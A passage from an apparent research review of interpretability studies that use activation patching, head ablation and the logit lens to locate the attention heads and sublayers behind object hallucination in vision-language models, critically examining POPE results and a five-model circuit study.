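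Liu and colleagues mainly compare the sizes of effects, ignoring their signs. On average, the size of the joint effect was 32% of the summed sizes of the single effects (range 7% to 69%), which they interpret as strong redundancy. But the percentage can also be low when components don't interact, if their effects have opposite signs. For example, if one component has an effect of +0.5 and another −0.3, their joint effect without any interaction is 0.2, which is 25% of the summed sizes (0.8).

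Their own results make this a serious possibility. Among the components they associate with correct answers, 61% to 83% of the individual effects were positive when the model answered correctly, and the rest were negative. If all the effects were the same size and each question had positive and negative effects in these proportions, cancellation alone would give ratios from 22% to 66%. The components may well be redundant, but the ratio doesn't show how redundant they are.

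Joint effects can also be larger than the sum of the individual effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers together in a text model, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum for the individual layers. They suggest that the layers may together perform a computation that none can perform alone.

Ablating a group of components at once deals with redundancy more directly. Lietzow and colleagues used patching to choose 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads, then set them to zero. When asked what colour strawberries usually are, the models changed 68% to 96% of their answers from the remembered colour to the one in the picture. When asked about the colour in the picture, they changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of their answers. This is good evidence that the heads are jointly necessary for answers from memory but not for answering colour questions in general.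 The evidence applies only to questions that the models had answered as expected in both versions, and it doesn't show that the same heads cause a wrong "yes" about a chair.

A model may need a group of attention heads to answer correctly, even if redirecting those heads is a poor way to control its answer. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, chosen by how much attention they pay to relevant parts of an image. Preventing the two most important sets from attending to the image lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while doing the same to random sets from the same layers had almost no effect. But when each set was forced to attend to one chosen part of the image, none of the selected sets changed the answer more reliably than random sets did. Kadir and Sonntag note that the model may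 need a set of heads but have too much redundancy for redirecting that set alone to change the answer.

### Where the signal is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether the component that patching identifies as carrying an error is also the best place to correct it. The test used 652 facts in GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored MLP activity around each layer, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited the weights at a given layer to make the model state something false.

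The patching results did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, facts with larger patching effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%.

This may be partly because the editing method worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for patching to predict. But when the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, patching still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer to the same kind of noisy input they had used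 for patching.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others. If so, patching would correctly show which activity carries a fact, but not where a change would be most effective. Similarly, the head with the largest indirect effect on the chair question may not be the best one to turn down. However, the experiments involved simple facts and permanent changes to weights, whereas hallucination studies often change activity only while the model runs.

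*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers the partial reply that some localisation methods are more useful for editing than others. Methods that look for components with a strong effect on the output tend to select those that turn stored knowledge into an answer in the required format. After edits to those components, the model could still produce the fact in a different format, and further training could bring it back. Edits to the components that retrieve the fact were more robust.

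Researchers can run a similar check for object hallucination. Turning down a late component might stop the model from answering "yes" to the chair question, while the model still mentions a chair when asked to describe the photograph. If the chair disappears from the description too, the intervention is more likely to have affected the source of the error than just the model's yes-or-no answers.

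## Which attention heads drive hallucination, and are they always the same ones?

Several groups have used these interventions to look for the attention heads behind hallucination, but they studied different errors. In some experiments, the model's caption includes an object that isn't in the picture. In others, the model accepts a false claim in the user's question, or what it learned in training conflicts with the picture. If the same heads caused all of these errors, heads found in one task should also affect the model's output in the others, including its answers to POPE's yes-or-no questions.

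### Heads that add objects to captions

Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 COCO photographs in detail and checked the objects in its captions against COCO's labels. They then set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured how much less probable the hallucinated words became:

influence = average of (word's probability in the full model − its probability without the component)

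Removing an attention sublayer had 3.5 times the effect of removing an MLP sublayer, although the MLP sublayers have twice as many parameters. So the researchers then tested the model's 1,024 heads one by one.

A head can have a large influence on hallucinated words just because the model needs it to write anything at all. To set such heads aside, Yang and colleagues subtracted each head's influence on correctly named objects and called the result the contrastive influence. Three invented heads show what the subtraction does:

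| Head | Influence on hallucinated words | Influence on correct words | Contrastive influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps write any word | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Promotes hallucinated words | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Holds back correct words | 0 | −0.008 | 0.008 |

The first head drops out, as it should. But the other two get the same score, and only one of them promotes hallucinations.

Selecting heads by contrastive score still worked better than selecting them by plain influence. Intervening on the 20 heads with the highest plain influence reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.8% to 41.8%, while intervening on the 20 with the highest contrastive scores reduced it to 29.6%. These heads lie mostly in the middle and later layers. Each head's score is small, about a percentage point of probability or less, so any large effect has to come from many heads combined.

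The selected heads gave 4.75 times as much attention to text (the request and the caption so far) as to the image. The heads with the lowest contrastive scores divided their attention much more evenly between the two. Yang and colleagues treat the heavier attention to text as a symptom, because some heads with the same imbalance have no particular effect on hallucinations. One example is head 4 in layer 31, which may just keep the text fluent.

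Word position might explain part of this pattern. Zohrabi and colleagues found that hallucinated objects tend to come late in the caption, when there is more text to attend to. A head whose influence grows with the length of the text would get a high contrastive score even if it treated real and hallucinated objects alike at any given position.

At each new word, the intervention behind these figures measures how much of a selected head's attention goes to text, and blocks that attention only if the share exceeds 40%. Reducing attention to text in randomly chosen heads had little effect. Three people rated the captions on a five-point scale. With the intervention, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 3.25 to 3.87, while the score for general quality fell from 3.99 to 3.85.

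In another version, the researchers retrained only 30 selected heads and the model's final output layer, with a penalty for attention to text. This lowered the share of captions with a hallucination to 35.0%, whereas retraining 30 random heads left it at 54.4%. Together, the two interventions are good evidence that the selected heads influence hallucinations in captions. These heads aren't the only source, however, since even the better method left the rate at more than half its original level.

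Increasing the same heads' attention to the image had no effect. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that more attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 halved the share of captions with a hallucination, but that intervention wasn't limited to 20 heads.

Larger models seem to have fewer heads of this kind. Yang and colleagues counted the heads whose contrastive influence was more than a quarter of the strongest head's, and found 42 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, 37 in the 13-billion model and 10 in the 34-billion model. This count depends on the strongest head, so one exceptional head could make a model appear to have few others. But the intervention also reduced hallucination less in the largest model, lowering the share of captions with a hallucination from 23.2% to 20.4%. Either fewer heads matter there, or more of the remaining errors come from somewhere else. The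 models also differ in training data and base language model, so size may not be the reason for these differences.

### The caption heads on yes-or-no questions

Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, applied the same intervention to other question formats. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it again worked well on captions, lowering the share that contained a hallucinated object from 52.2% to 33.2%. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial split stayed at 80.9%. On a multiple-choice version of POPE, in which the model picks one of four objects, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.1%.

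So the heads that matter most for hallucinated words in captions may have little to do with a wrong "yes". A simpler explanation is that the intervention rarely applied, because it acts only when a head gives enough attention to text, and a POPE question contains far less text than a half-written caption. Removing the 20 heads outright on POPE questions would show which explanation is right.

Qian and colleagues also ranked the heads separately for each format. They used the logit lens to read the probability of each answer just before and just after a head adds its output to the residual stream. A head scores high if it raises the probability of the correct answer more than that of the incorrect one, and they classify heads with low scores as promoting hallucination. The questions cover both present and absent objects, so a head that always raises the probability of "yes" scores about zero.

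The ranking of heads for POPE's adversarial split closely matched the ranking for the random split (correlation 0.82). It matched the ranking for POPE questions about photographs from a different dataset about equally well (0.84). Its correlation with the ranking for multiple-choice questions about the same photographs was only 0.12. In a second model, Qwen-VL-Chat, the rankings for POPE and for captions were uncorrelated (−0.01).

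These numbers show that the heads nearest the answer depend on the format. This is expected because the score measures a head's direct contribution to particular words, and a head that promotes "Yes" need not promote "B" or "chair". The same earlier heads could still determine in every format whether the model treats the chair as present. This score would miss them because their effects pass through later components.

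The heads that score badly on POPE also have little effect on POPE accuracy. Qian and colleagues set the 20 worst heads to zero and doubled the output of the best ones, which raised adversarial accuracy from 80.9% to 82.8%. When they instead kept the worst heads at 80% of their normal strength, accuracy was still 82.0%, so more than half of the improvement came from strengthening helpful heads. The published accuracy and F1 also imply that the full intervention lowered the hallucination rate only from about 15% to 13%, and that most of the accuracy gain came from recognizing objects the model had previously missed.

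### How the image reaches the answer

Captions and POPE answers may also draw on the image by different routes. When Qian and colleagues stopped the output positions from attending to the image, LLaVA's POPE accuracy fell by only one to two points, but the share of hallucinated objects in its captions rose from 14.6% to 32.4%. When they stopped the words of the question from attending to the image, POPE accuracy fell to about 50%. They conclude that image information reaches a yes-or-no answer through the words of the question, while a caption also needs to draw on the image directly.

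This conclusion is sound if the experiment treated the last position of the prompt, where the yes-or-no answer forms, as output. If it treated that position as part of the question, the first block would leave the answer's access to the image intact and the second would remove the image entirely, so both POPE results would be trivial.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, used activation patching to trace image information through two models. They asked each model about objects that were present in 500 COCO photographs, added noise to the photographs, and restored one component at a time. They repeated this for seven groups of positions, including the patches that show the object, the object's name in the question and the last position. Their recovery rate is the indirect effect on the probability of "yes" as a share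 of the total effect.

The attention sublayers in the middle of the network had strong effects at the last position. Around layer 15 of 32, that position began to attend much more to the object's image patches and to its name in the question. The model seems to combine the question with what the photograph shows in these layers.

Every object was present, so the correct answer was always "yes" and the experiment traces correct recognition rather than hallucination. Yin and colleagues found that noise makes LLaVA-1.5-7B less likely to answer "yes". A component that restores the model's usual tendency to answer "yes" would therefore get a high recovery rate even if it carried no information about the object.

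The researchers then copied the outputs of the most influential layers into later ones, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's adversarial accuracy from 79.0% to 85.2%. The accuracy and F1 imply that recall rose from 73% to 79% while the hallucination rate fell from about 15% to 9%. If the model had only become more or less ready to say "yes", both rates would have moved in the same direction. Using only the first ten layers gave 78.5% accuracy and using only the last ten gave 80.4%, so the middle layers seem to matter most.

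Still, the starting point is low, since the same model reached 83.1% in Jayakumar and Thilak's evaluation. Newer models improved much less, with Qwen2-VL-7B going from 88.5% to 89.0% on POPE. Strengthening the components that recognise real objects can evidently reduce hallucinations, but this doesn't mean those components caused them.

A single head can also pass on evidence for both "yes" and "no". In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide each head's output into a part from image tokens and a part from text tokens. The division is exact because the output is a weighted sum over positions. They then estimate how each part affects the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no".

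Suppose that, for the absent chair, the image part of a head lowers this difference by 0.4 and the text part raises it by 0.6. Removing the whole head would lower the difference by only about 0.2, so the head would look unimportant in an ordinary ablation, even though removing the text part alone would lower it by 0.6. Cheng and colleagues suppress the text part of such heads and leave the image part unchanged. They choose the heads again for every word the model generates, so the method doesn't assume a fixed set of hallucination heads.

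On yes-or-no questions, however, the method suppresses text more strongly where the text favours "yes" than where it favours "no". That could make the model say "no" more often whatever the picture shows. If Qian and colleagues are right that the image reaches the answer through the question, the text part also contains visual evidence, not just language priors. The 4.75 to 1 ratio in captions calls for the same caution, because attention to text may include attention to information from the picture.

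### When the question contains a false claim

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models with prompts that overstated the number of objects in a picture by one to five, such as a request to describe four water lilies when the photograph shows three. The models often corrected the user when the picture had two to four objects, but with more than four, they went along with the false number up to 80% or 90% of the time. They had counted the same objects correctly when asked directly.

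The researchers ablated heads one at a time, replacing a head's output at every position with its average over all positions in that input. This erases whatever the head contributes about one word or patch in particular. They ranked the heads by how often the model then switched to the true number, and ablated the best ones together. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers:

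| Model | Heads ablated | Follows false number, normally | With random heads ablated | With chosen heads ablated | POPE accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 89.3%, 89.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 85.0%, 86.0% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 86.3%, 87.3% |

The models gave the true number 71% to 78% of the time, up from 31% to 46%, so they hadn't merely stopped mentioning numbers. Their ability to count when asked directly either hardly changed or improved. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a few heads are necessary for an error but largely unnecessary for the task itself.

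Ablating the same heads also made the models less likely to repeat a false colour named in the prompt. The share of answers that followed the false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The heads therefore help the models repeat claims from the prompt, not just numbers.

These heads don't seem to cause POPE errors, since the overall error rate barely changed. This makes sense because "Is there a chair in the image?" contains no claim for the model to copy. Accuracy alone can't rule out an effect, though, because an increase in missed objects could offset a drop in wrong "yes" answers.

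The result also depends on how many heads are ablated. In Qwen2-VL, ablating three heads corrected 67% of the errors, but ablating ten corrected only 3%, apparently because the model could no longer produce normal text. A researcher who tried only the larger group might have concluded that none of these heads was involved.

Jiang and colleagues studied questions that wrongly assume an object is present. They copied each head's activity from a run with a neutral question into a run with the misleading one, and measured how this changed the logit difference, averaged over 256 examples. They call a head "driving" if the patch raises the difference, which means the head had been pushing the model towards the false claim, and "resisting" if the patch lowers it. Both kinds appeared in all five models, mostly in the middle and later layers. The driving effects added up to about 1.5 times the resisting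 ones and were spread over more heads. On average, the five strongest heads accounted for 14% of the total driving effect, compared with 27% of the resisting effect.

The researchers then set the heads to zero while the models answered 500 new questions. The models accepted fewer false claims without the driving heads and more without the resisting heads. Removing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. This control is weaker than the one in the counting study because the random heads came from any layer. Other heads from the middle and later layers might have had a similar effect.

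The driving heads, chosen on false claims about objects, also mattered for false claims about attributes and relations. The table shows how often each model accepted such claims before and after the ablation:

| Model | Driving heads | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8% → 22.5% | 55.4% → 48.4% | 56.9% → 47.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5% → 25.9% | 55.7% → 44.3% | 58.8% → 55.5% |
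| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0% → 42.9% | 84.9% → 59.1% | 80.3% → 62.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4% → 22.4% | 65.4% → 33.0% | 67.7% → 47.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4% → 66.1% | 94.3% → 77.4% | 92.5% → 79.5% |

Every rate fell, but at least half of the errors about objects remained in each model, and about 85% remained in Qwen3-VL-8B. Other components must therefore be able to produce the same mistake.

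The heads also help some models answer correctly. Jiang and colleagues built a version of the intervention that switches off the driving heads only when a detector finds a conflict between the question and the image. Even so, accuracy on neutral questions fell from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA-7B and from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3-8B. In the other three models, it stayed within two points of the original. Mistakes by the detector could explain some of the loss.

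The two studies of false claims point to different parts of the network. In the counting study, seven of the ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL are in the first layer, whereas the driving heads in the other study are mostly in the middle and later layers. The counting study intervened at every position, so it could detect a head that acts as soon as the model reads the false number. Both sets of heads could still belong to one pathway, in which early heads help the model process the number and later heads bring it to the answer. To test this, researchers could ablate the early heads and check whether the later ones stop driving the error.

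### When memory conflicts with the image

A language prior is a kind of stored knowledge, so the heads that supply facts from memory could plausibly cause the wrong "yes". Lietzow and colleagues looked for such heads using the pictures of recoloured objects described earlier. The models' main difficulty was that they reported the colour in the picture when they should have used stored knowledge, which is the reverse of a language prior. When asked what colour strawberries usually are, they answered correctly 92% to 96% of the time if the picture showed a normally coloured object, but only 18% to 56% if it showed a recoloured one.

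When the models answered from memory, doing so required between 8 and 24 heads in the second half of the network. Some of these heads write the answer directly, but the researchers think most of them control which information later components receive. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads shift their attention between the image and the text depending on the question. In PaliGemma, they attend to the image about equally regardless of the question, but extract different information from it. A method that searches for heads by their attention to text would therefore miss those in PaliGemma.

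The heads aren't specific to colour. The researchers repeated the search on other strange images, such as a cube-shaped watermelon and a snowman in the desert, and found 66 of the 74 heads again across the five models. This second search used only 17 to 33 examples per model. Ablating the heads it found changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on memory and 4% to 14% of the answers based on the picture.

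If these heads carry the expectation that tables come with chairs into the answer, ablating them should also reduce hallucinations on POPE. The colour results cast some doubt on this, because POPE asks what is in the picture, and the ablation changed at most 7.5% of the models' answers to questions about the picture. But the models had got those answers right, and the colours were in plain view. A prior would have more influence when the visual evidence is weak, so POPE's wrong "yes" answers would be a better test.

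### Inherited from the language model?

Developers usually build a VLM by training an existing language model on images, so some of the heads behind hallucination may have formed before the image training. Yang and colleagues gave the same captions to LLaVA and to Vicuna, the text-only model it is based on, with a placeholder instead of the image. The strongest hallucination head attended to the caption's words in nearly the same way in both models, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would be identical). For the head at the other end of the ranking, the similarity was 0.63. The gap between the two heads was larger in MiniGPT-4, at 0.93 against 0.59. The researchers also repeated LLaVA's image training and found that attention changed more slowly in the top three hallucination heads than in the heads at the other end.

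Some of this similarity arises because these heads attend mostly to text. Such a head will behave much the same with or without an image, and training on images is unlikely to change it much. The comparison shows that LLaVA kept an attention pattern from Vicuna, but it doesn't show that this pattern makes Vicuna favour the same wrong words.

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image encoders and training, but both start from the language model Qwen2. Five of their top ten prompt-copying heads are the same, including the first two in each ranking. Qwen2-7B has 784 heads, so two random sets of ten would rarely have even one in common. Some overlap is more likely because many of the top heads are in the first layer, seven in one model and five in the other. Four of these match, but only about one would if they were chosen at random from that layer's 28 heads.

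This makes it likely that the copying heads come from Qwen2, as the study of prompt-induced hallucination concludes. The third model, Janus-Pro, has a different base and a mostly different list of copying heads, although its strongest head is also in the first layer. The next step is to run the text-only Qwen2 on false statements about a written description and ablate the same heads. Inheritance would also explain why the heads are useful, because a language model constantly has to repeat names and numbers from its prompt, which are usually correct.

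### One mechanism or several?

The table sets out where each group found its heads and how far the results carried over to other tasks or models:

| Study | Task | Components | Layers | Carries over to | Does not carry over to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Objects added to captions | 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Middle and later | Multiple-choice questions | POPE |
| Li and colleagues | "Yes" for objects that are present | Attention and MLP sublayers | Mainly middle | POPE, by strengthening them | Gains are small in newer models |
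| Qian and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers | 20 heads that favour wrong answers | Varies | Other POPE questions | Multiple choice, captions |
| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | False numbers in the prompt | 3 to 10 heads | First, some middle | False colours; half of the top ten shared by two models | POPE |
| Jiang and colleagues | False claims about objects | 30 to 64 driving heads | Middle and later | False claims about attributes and relations | Not tested on POPE |
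| Lietzow and colleagues | Memory against the image | 8 to 24 heads | Second half | Conflicts about shape and setting | Answers about what is visible |

The evidence favours several mechanisms of hallucination over a single one. Heads identified using misleading information from one source usually also matter when the content of that information changes, so heads that copy a false number also copy a false colour. They matter much less when the misleading information comes from a different source. Intervening on caption heads and intervening on prompt-copying heads each had a large effect on the heads' own task but almost none on POPE accuracy.

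The layers where these heads appear are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because they depend partly on the method. Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last position and acknowledge that this may underestimate the role of earlier components. The studies also used different models and chose heads differently, so a mismatch between their lists of heads doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Heads near the output could also differ between tasks even if they share an earlier source.

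A fairer comparison would use one model, find the heads for each task with the same method, and ablate every set on every task, with random heads from the same layers as a control. The mechanisms would be separate if ablating each set affected only its own task, but the heads would belong to one mechanism if ablating any of the sets reduced wrong "yes" answers by about the same amount. Until someone runs this test, heads found in captioning or counting studies are poor candidates for explaining a wrong "yes" about a chair, and researchers need to use POPE questions to find the heads responsible.

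## What did the five-model circuit study on POPE find?

Liu and colleagues tested the circuit claim most directly by using POPE questions to look for the components behind a wrong "yes". They studied whole attention and MLP sublayers instead of single heads. In all five models, they found a "visual grounding pathway", which they associate with correct answers, and a "hallucination pathway", which they associate with errors. Turning down the hallucination pathway removed 40% to 76% of the hallucinations.

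### Models and procedure

The five open models differ in how the image reaches the language model:

| Model | How the image enters | Language model | Layers | Sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Image tokens in the text sequence | Qwen3 | 36 | 72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Image tokens in the text sequence | Mistral | 32 | 64 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention layers | Llama 3 | 40 | 80 |
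| InternVL3-8B | Image tokens in the text sequence | Qwen2.5 | 28 | 56 |
| InternVL3-14B | Image tokens in the text sequence | Qwen2.5 | 48 | 96 |

Each model answered 1,000 questions from the adversarial split, first with the original photograph and then with heavy noise on the image tokens. Liu and colleagues then patched one sublayer at a time and recorded its indirect effect.

Scoring sublayers instead of heads keeps the search computationally manageable, but it hides differences between heads in the same sublayer. If one head pushes the answer towards "yes" and another towards "no", the attention sublayer containing them still gets a single score.

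By their description, all 1,000 questions are about absent objects, so the model either correctly says "no" or hallucinates. The published rates cast some doubt on this. LLaVA hallucinates on 13.4% of these questions but on 5.0% in a later test on the same split, a gap too large to be chance. The five models' rates on the 1,000 questions (12.6% to 15.9%) are much closer to their overall error rates in the later test (11.5% to 15.2%), which include missed objects. The 1,000 questions may also have covered present objects, with any wrong answer counted as hallucination. In that case, most of the errors used to find LLaVA's circuit could be missed objects.

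The researchers used 1,000 questions to find the circuit and a separate 500 for later interventions, but POPE has only 500 photographs. If they drew the questions at random, nearly nine in ten intervention questions share a photograph with at least one question used to find the circuit.

### How a sublayer gets its label

Liu and colleagues scaled each sublayer's indirect effect on a question by that question's total effect, then compared the scaled effects between correctly answered and hallucinated questions. They included a sublayer in the circuit if the difference was statistically significant and large enough.

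The study judges significance with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have the same size or spread. Testing 72 sublayers at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false alarms by chance, so the study applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests, and keeps that result and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the sublayers it keeps should be false alarms.

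They measure the size of the difference with Cohen's d:

d = (average effect on correct answers − average effect on hallucinated answers) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that restoring an MLP sublayer changes the logit difference by +0.20 on average when the model is right and by −0.04 when it hallucinates, with a standard deviation of 0.60. Dividing the difference between these averages, 0.24, by 0.60 gives d = +0.40. The sublayer goes into the grounding pathway because d is positive and its absolute value is above 0.3. A sublayer with d = −0.40 would go into the hallucination pathway.

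With groups of this size, the requirement on d mostly determines which sublayers qualify. For 131 hallucinations and 869 correct answers, a d of 0.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, which easily survives the correction. A d of 0.3 is a small difference: if the effects in both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a sublayer that barely qualified would separate hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.58. The strongest grounding sublayer in the study (d = +1.59) would reach 0.87, and the strongest hallucination sublayer (d = −0.89) about 0.74.

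The rule selects sublayers by correlation, even though it uses measurements from patching. It picks those whose effects differ between right and wrong answers. A negative d means only that restoring the sublayer helps the correct answer more, or hurts it less, when the model hallucinates, not that the sublayer pushes the model towards "yes".

### What the circuits contain

The circuits have between 26 and 48 sublayers:

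| Model | In the circuit | Share of all sublayers | Grounding | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26 | 36% | 14 | 12 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 48 | 75% | 18 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 31 | 39% | 11 | 20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27 | 48% | 21 | 6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 45 | 47% | 29 | 16 |

The circuits are mostly large. In LLaVA, the two pathways together take up three quarters of the network, and the hallucination pathway alone takes up almost half. Only InternVL3-8B comes close to having a few parts that someone could switch off, since its hallucination pathway consists of six of its 56 sublayers.

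Liu and colleagues repeated the selection with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.35 to check that the result didn't depend on the cutoff. Both pathways kept at least five sublayers in every model, and their membership usually changed little. The hallucination pathway of InternVL3-14B was the least stable, shrinking from 16 sublayers to nine at the higher threshold. This check used the same 1,000 questions, so it doesn't show whether new questions would yield the same sublayers.

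Liu and colleagues say the hallucination sublayers are concentrated in early layers and at both ends of the network, and the grounding sublayers in the middle and later layers. The strongest sublayers often break this pattern. In Qwen3-VL, the strongest grounding sublayer is in the very first layer, and the three strongest hallucination sublayers are all in the last tenth of the network. In Llama, the three strongest grounding sublayers are all in the first third, while two of the three strongest hallucination sublayers are at 41% and 49% of the depth. The description is also hard to contradict, because "early layers and both ends" covers much of the network.

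In Llama, the strongest grounding sublayer is the attention in layer 3 (d = +0.91). The researchers take this as a sign that the method works, since this is a cross-attention layer that reads the image. But the third strongest is the MLP in layer 1 (d = +0.86), which is hard to explain because the image first enters the model at layer 3. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from Llama-3.2-Vision places the cross-attention layers at 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 38. Noise that affects only the image can't change anything in layer 1, so the MLP's activity would be the same in the clean and noisy runs, and restoring it would have no effect.

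The noise may also have reached the text. According to Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation, the text sequence of these models contains a placeholder token where the image belongs, and noise added to "visual tokens" at the input might have landed on it. Some of the effects measured in Llama would then come from damaged text instead of missing visual information.

### Redundancy and the change of sign

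Liu and colleagues also restored whole pathways at once, using 400 questions per model. The joint effect averaged 32% of the summed sizes of the individual effects, which they interpreted as redundancy. The ratio was similarly low for correct and hallucinated answers, so they found no sign that the sublayers interact differently when the model hallucinates.

The pattern across pathways also fits the alternative explanation, that individual effects cancel each other out. If the effects of a pathway's k sublayers were unrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected ratio would be about 1/√k, or 0.41 for six sublayers and 0.18 for 30. The published ratios are 0.69 and 0.50 for the six hallucination sublayers of InternVL3-8B, and 0.19 and 0.07 for the 30 in LLaVA. Across all pathways, the formula gives an average of 0.26, close to the measured 0.32.

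The finding that they emphasise most is a change of sign. These are the average effects of restoring a single sublayer, where a positive number means that the answer moves towards the correct one:

| Model | Grounding, correct answers | Grounding, hallucinated answers | Hallucination, correct answers | Hallucination, hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.59 | −1.08 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
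| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | +0.51 | −0.31 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.83 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.67 | −0.28 | −0.46 | +0.09 |

In every model, restoring a grounding sublayer helps when the model is right and hurts when it hallucinates. Liu and colleagues conclude that during a hallucination, the language prior has taken over these sublayers so that they carry the wrong answer, and that visual evidence is neither missing nor weak. Their selection rule guarantees part of the difference in effects, because they chose sublayers that had larger effects on correct answers. The rule doesn't guarantee negative effects during hallucinations, but patching can produce those simply because the clean run ends in the wrong answer.

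More surprisingly, when the model hallucinates, restoring one of these sublayers moves the answer slightly towards the correct one in four of the five models. Restoring them moves the answer away from the correct one mainly when the model is right. Sublayers that weaken whatever answer the rest of the network favours would produce much the same pattern, so "hallucination pathway" is a doubtful name on these numbers alone.

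### A check with the logit lens

To test the labels without patching, Liu and colleagues applied the logit lens to 200 questions per model. They read the logit difference after every layer to measure how much each layer changed it. If the labels are right, grounding layers should raise the difference when the model answers correctly and lower it when the model hallucinates, and hallucination layers should do the opposite.

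Four of the five models behaved as predicted. In Qwen3-VL, for example, a grounding layer raised the difference by an average of 1.62 for correct answers and lowered it by an average of 0.79 for hallucinated ones. A hallucination layer had the opposite effect, lowering the difference by an average of 0.68 for correct answers and raising it by an average of 0.46 for hallucinated ones. LLaVA gave the weakest result of the four, and its hallucination layers barely affected correct answers.

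The check failed for Llama. On hallucinated answers, the two kinds of layer didn't differ reliably (p = 0.43). Its grounding layers also had the opposite of the expected effect, lowering the difference for correct answers and raising it for hallucinated ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because the cross-attention layers prevent the logit lens from following a single path through the model. They still consider Llama's labels confirmed because Llama responded best to the intervention.

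In all five models, the hallucination layers moved the answer towards "no" on average when the model hallucinated, which agrees with the patching results. So even where the check succeeded, it doesn't show that these layers produce the wrong "yes". A layer may also contain one sublayer from each pathway, which makes the comparison less clear. LLaVA has only 32 layers but 48 sublayers in its circuit, so at least 16 layers must have both of their sublayers in the circuit.

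A separate patching experiment on POPE errors appears to contradict the idea that any layer controls the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, applied the logit lens to three models, including InternVL3-8B. In 68.5% to 91% of their errors, the correct answer ranked first at some middle layer. Zhang then replaced the residual stream at one layer and position with activity from another question the model had answered correctly. This corrected at most one error in 50, whichever layer and position Zhang chose.

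However, Zhang used only pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, so that the patch couldn't just copy in the right word. This meant that a question with a wrong "yes" received activity from a question with a correct "yes". Both runs favoured "yes", so the patch was unlikely to produce many correct "no" answers. The result is therefore only weak evidence against a circuit.

The one exception was a single attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3-8B. Replacing its activity corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample, while doing the same to a neighbouring head corrected none. Random noise of the same size in the same head corrected seven, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the head. The study found nothing similar in the other two models.

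### Turning the hallucination pathway down

The main causal test multiplies the output of every hallucination sublayer by a number s while the model runs. Liu and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on 100 questions, chose one for each model, and report the results on 400 others:

| Model | Sublayers and s | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | All 12, 0.25 | 88.2% → 87.2% | 8.4% → 4.0% | 52% |
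| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Strongest 10 of 30, 0.5 | 88.5% → 88.5% | 5.0% → 3.0% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | All 20, 0.5 | 84.8% → 84.6% | 18.4% → 4.4% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | All 6, 0.5 | 88.4% → 86.4% | 15.6% → 5.6% | 64% |
| InternVL3-14B | All 16, 0.5 | 88.0% → 87.8% | 15.5% → 9.0% | 42% |

Accuracy never falls by more than two points, partly because the researchers looked for settings that kept the drop within that limit on the first 100 questions. In LLaVA, scaling all 30 sublayers lowered accuracy too much, so they scaled only the ten with the largest d.

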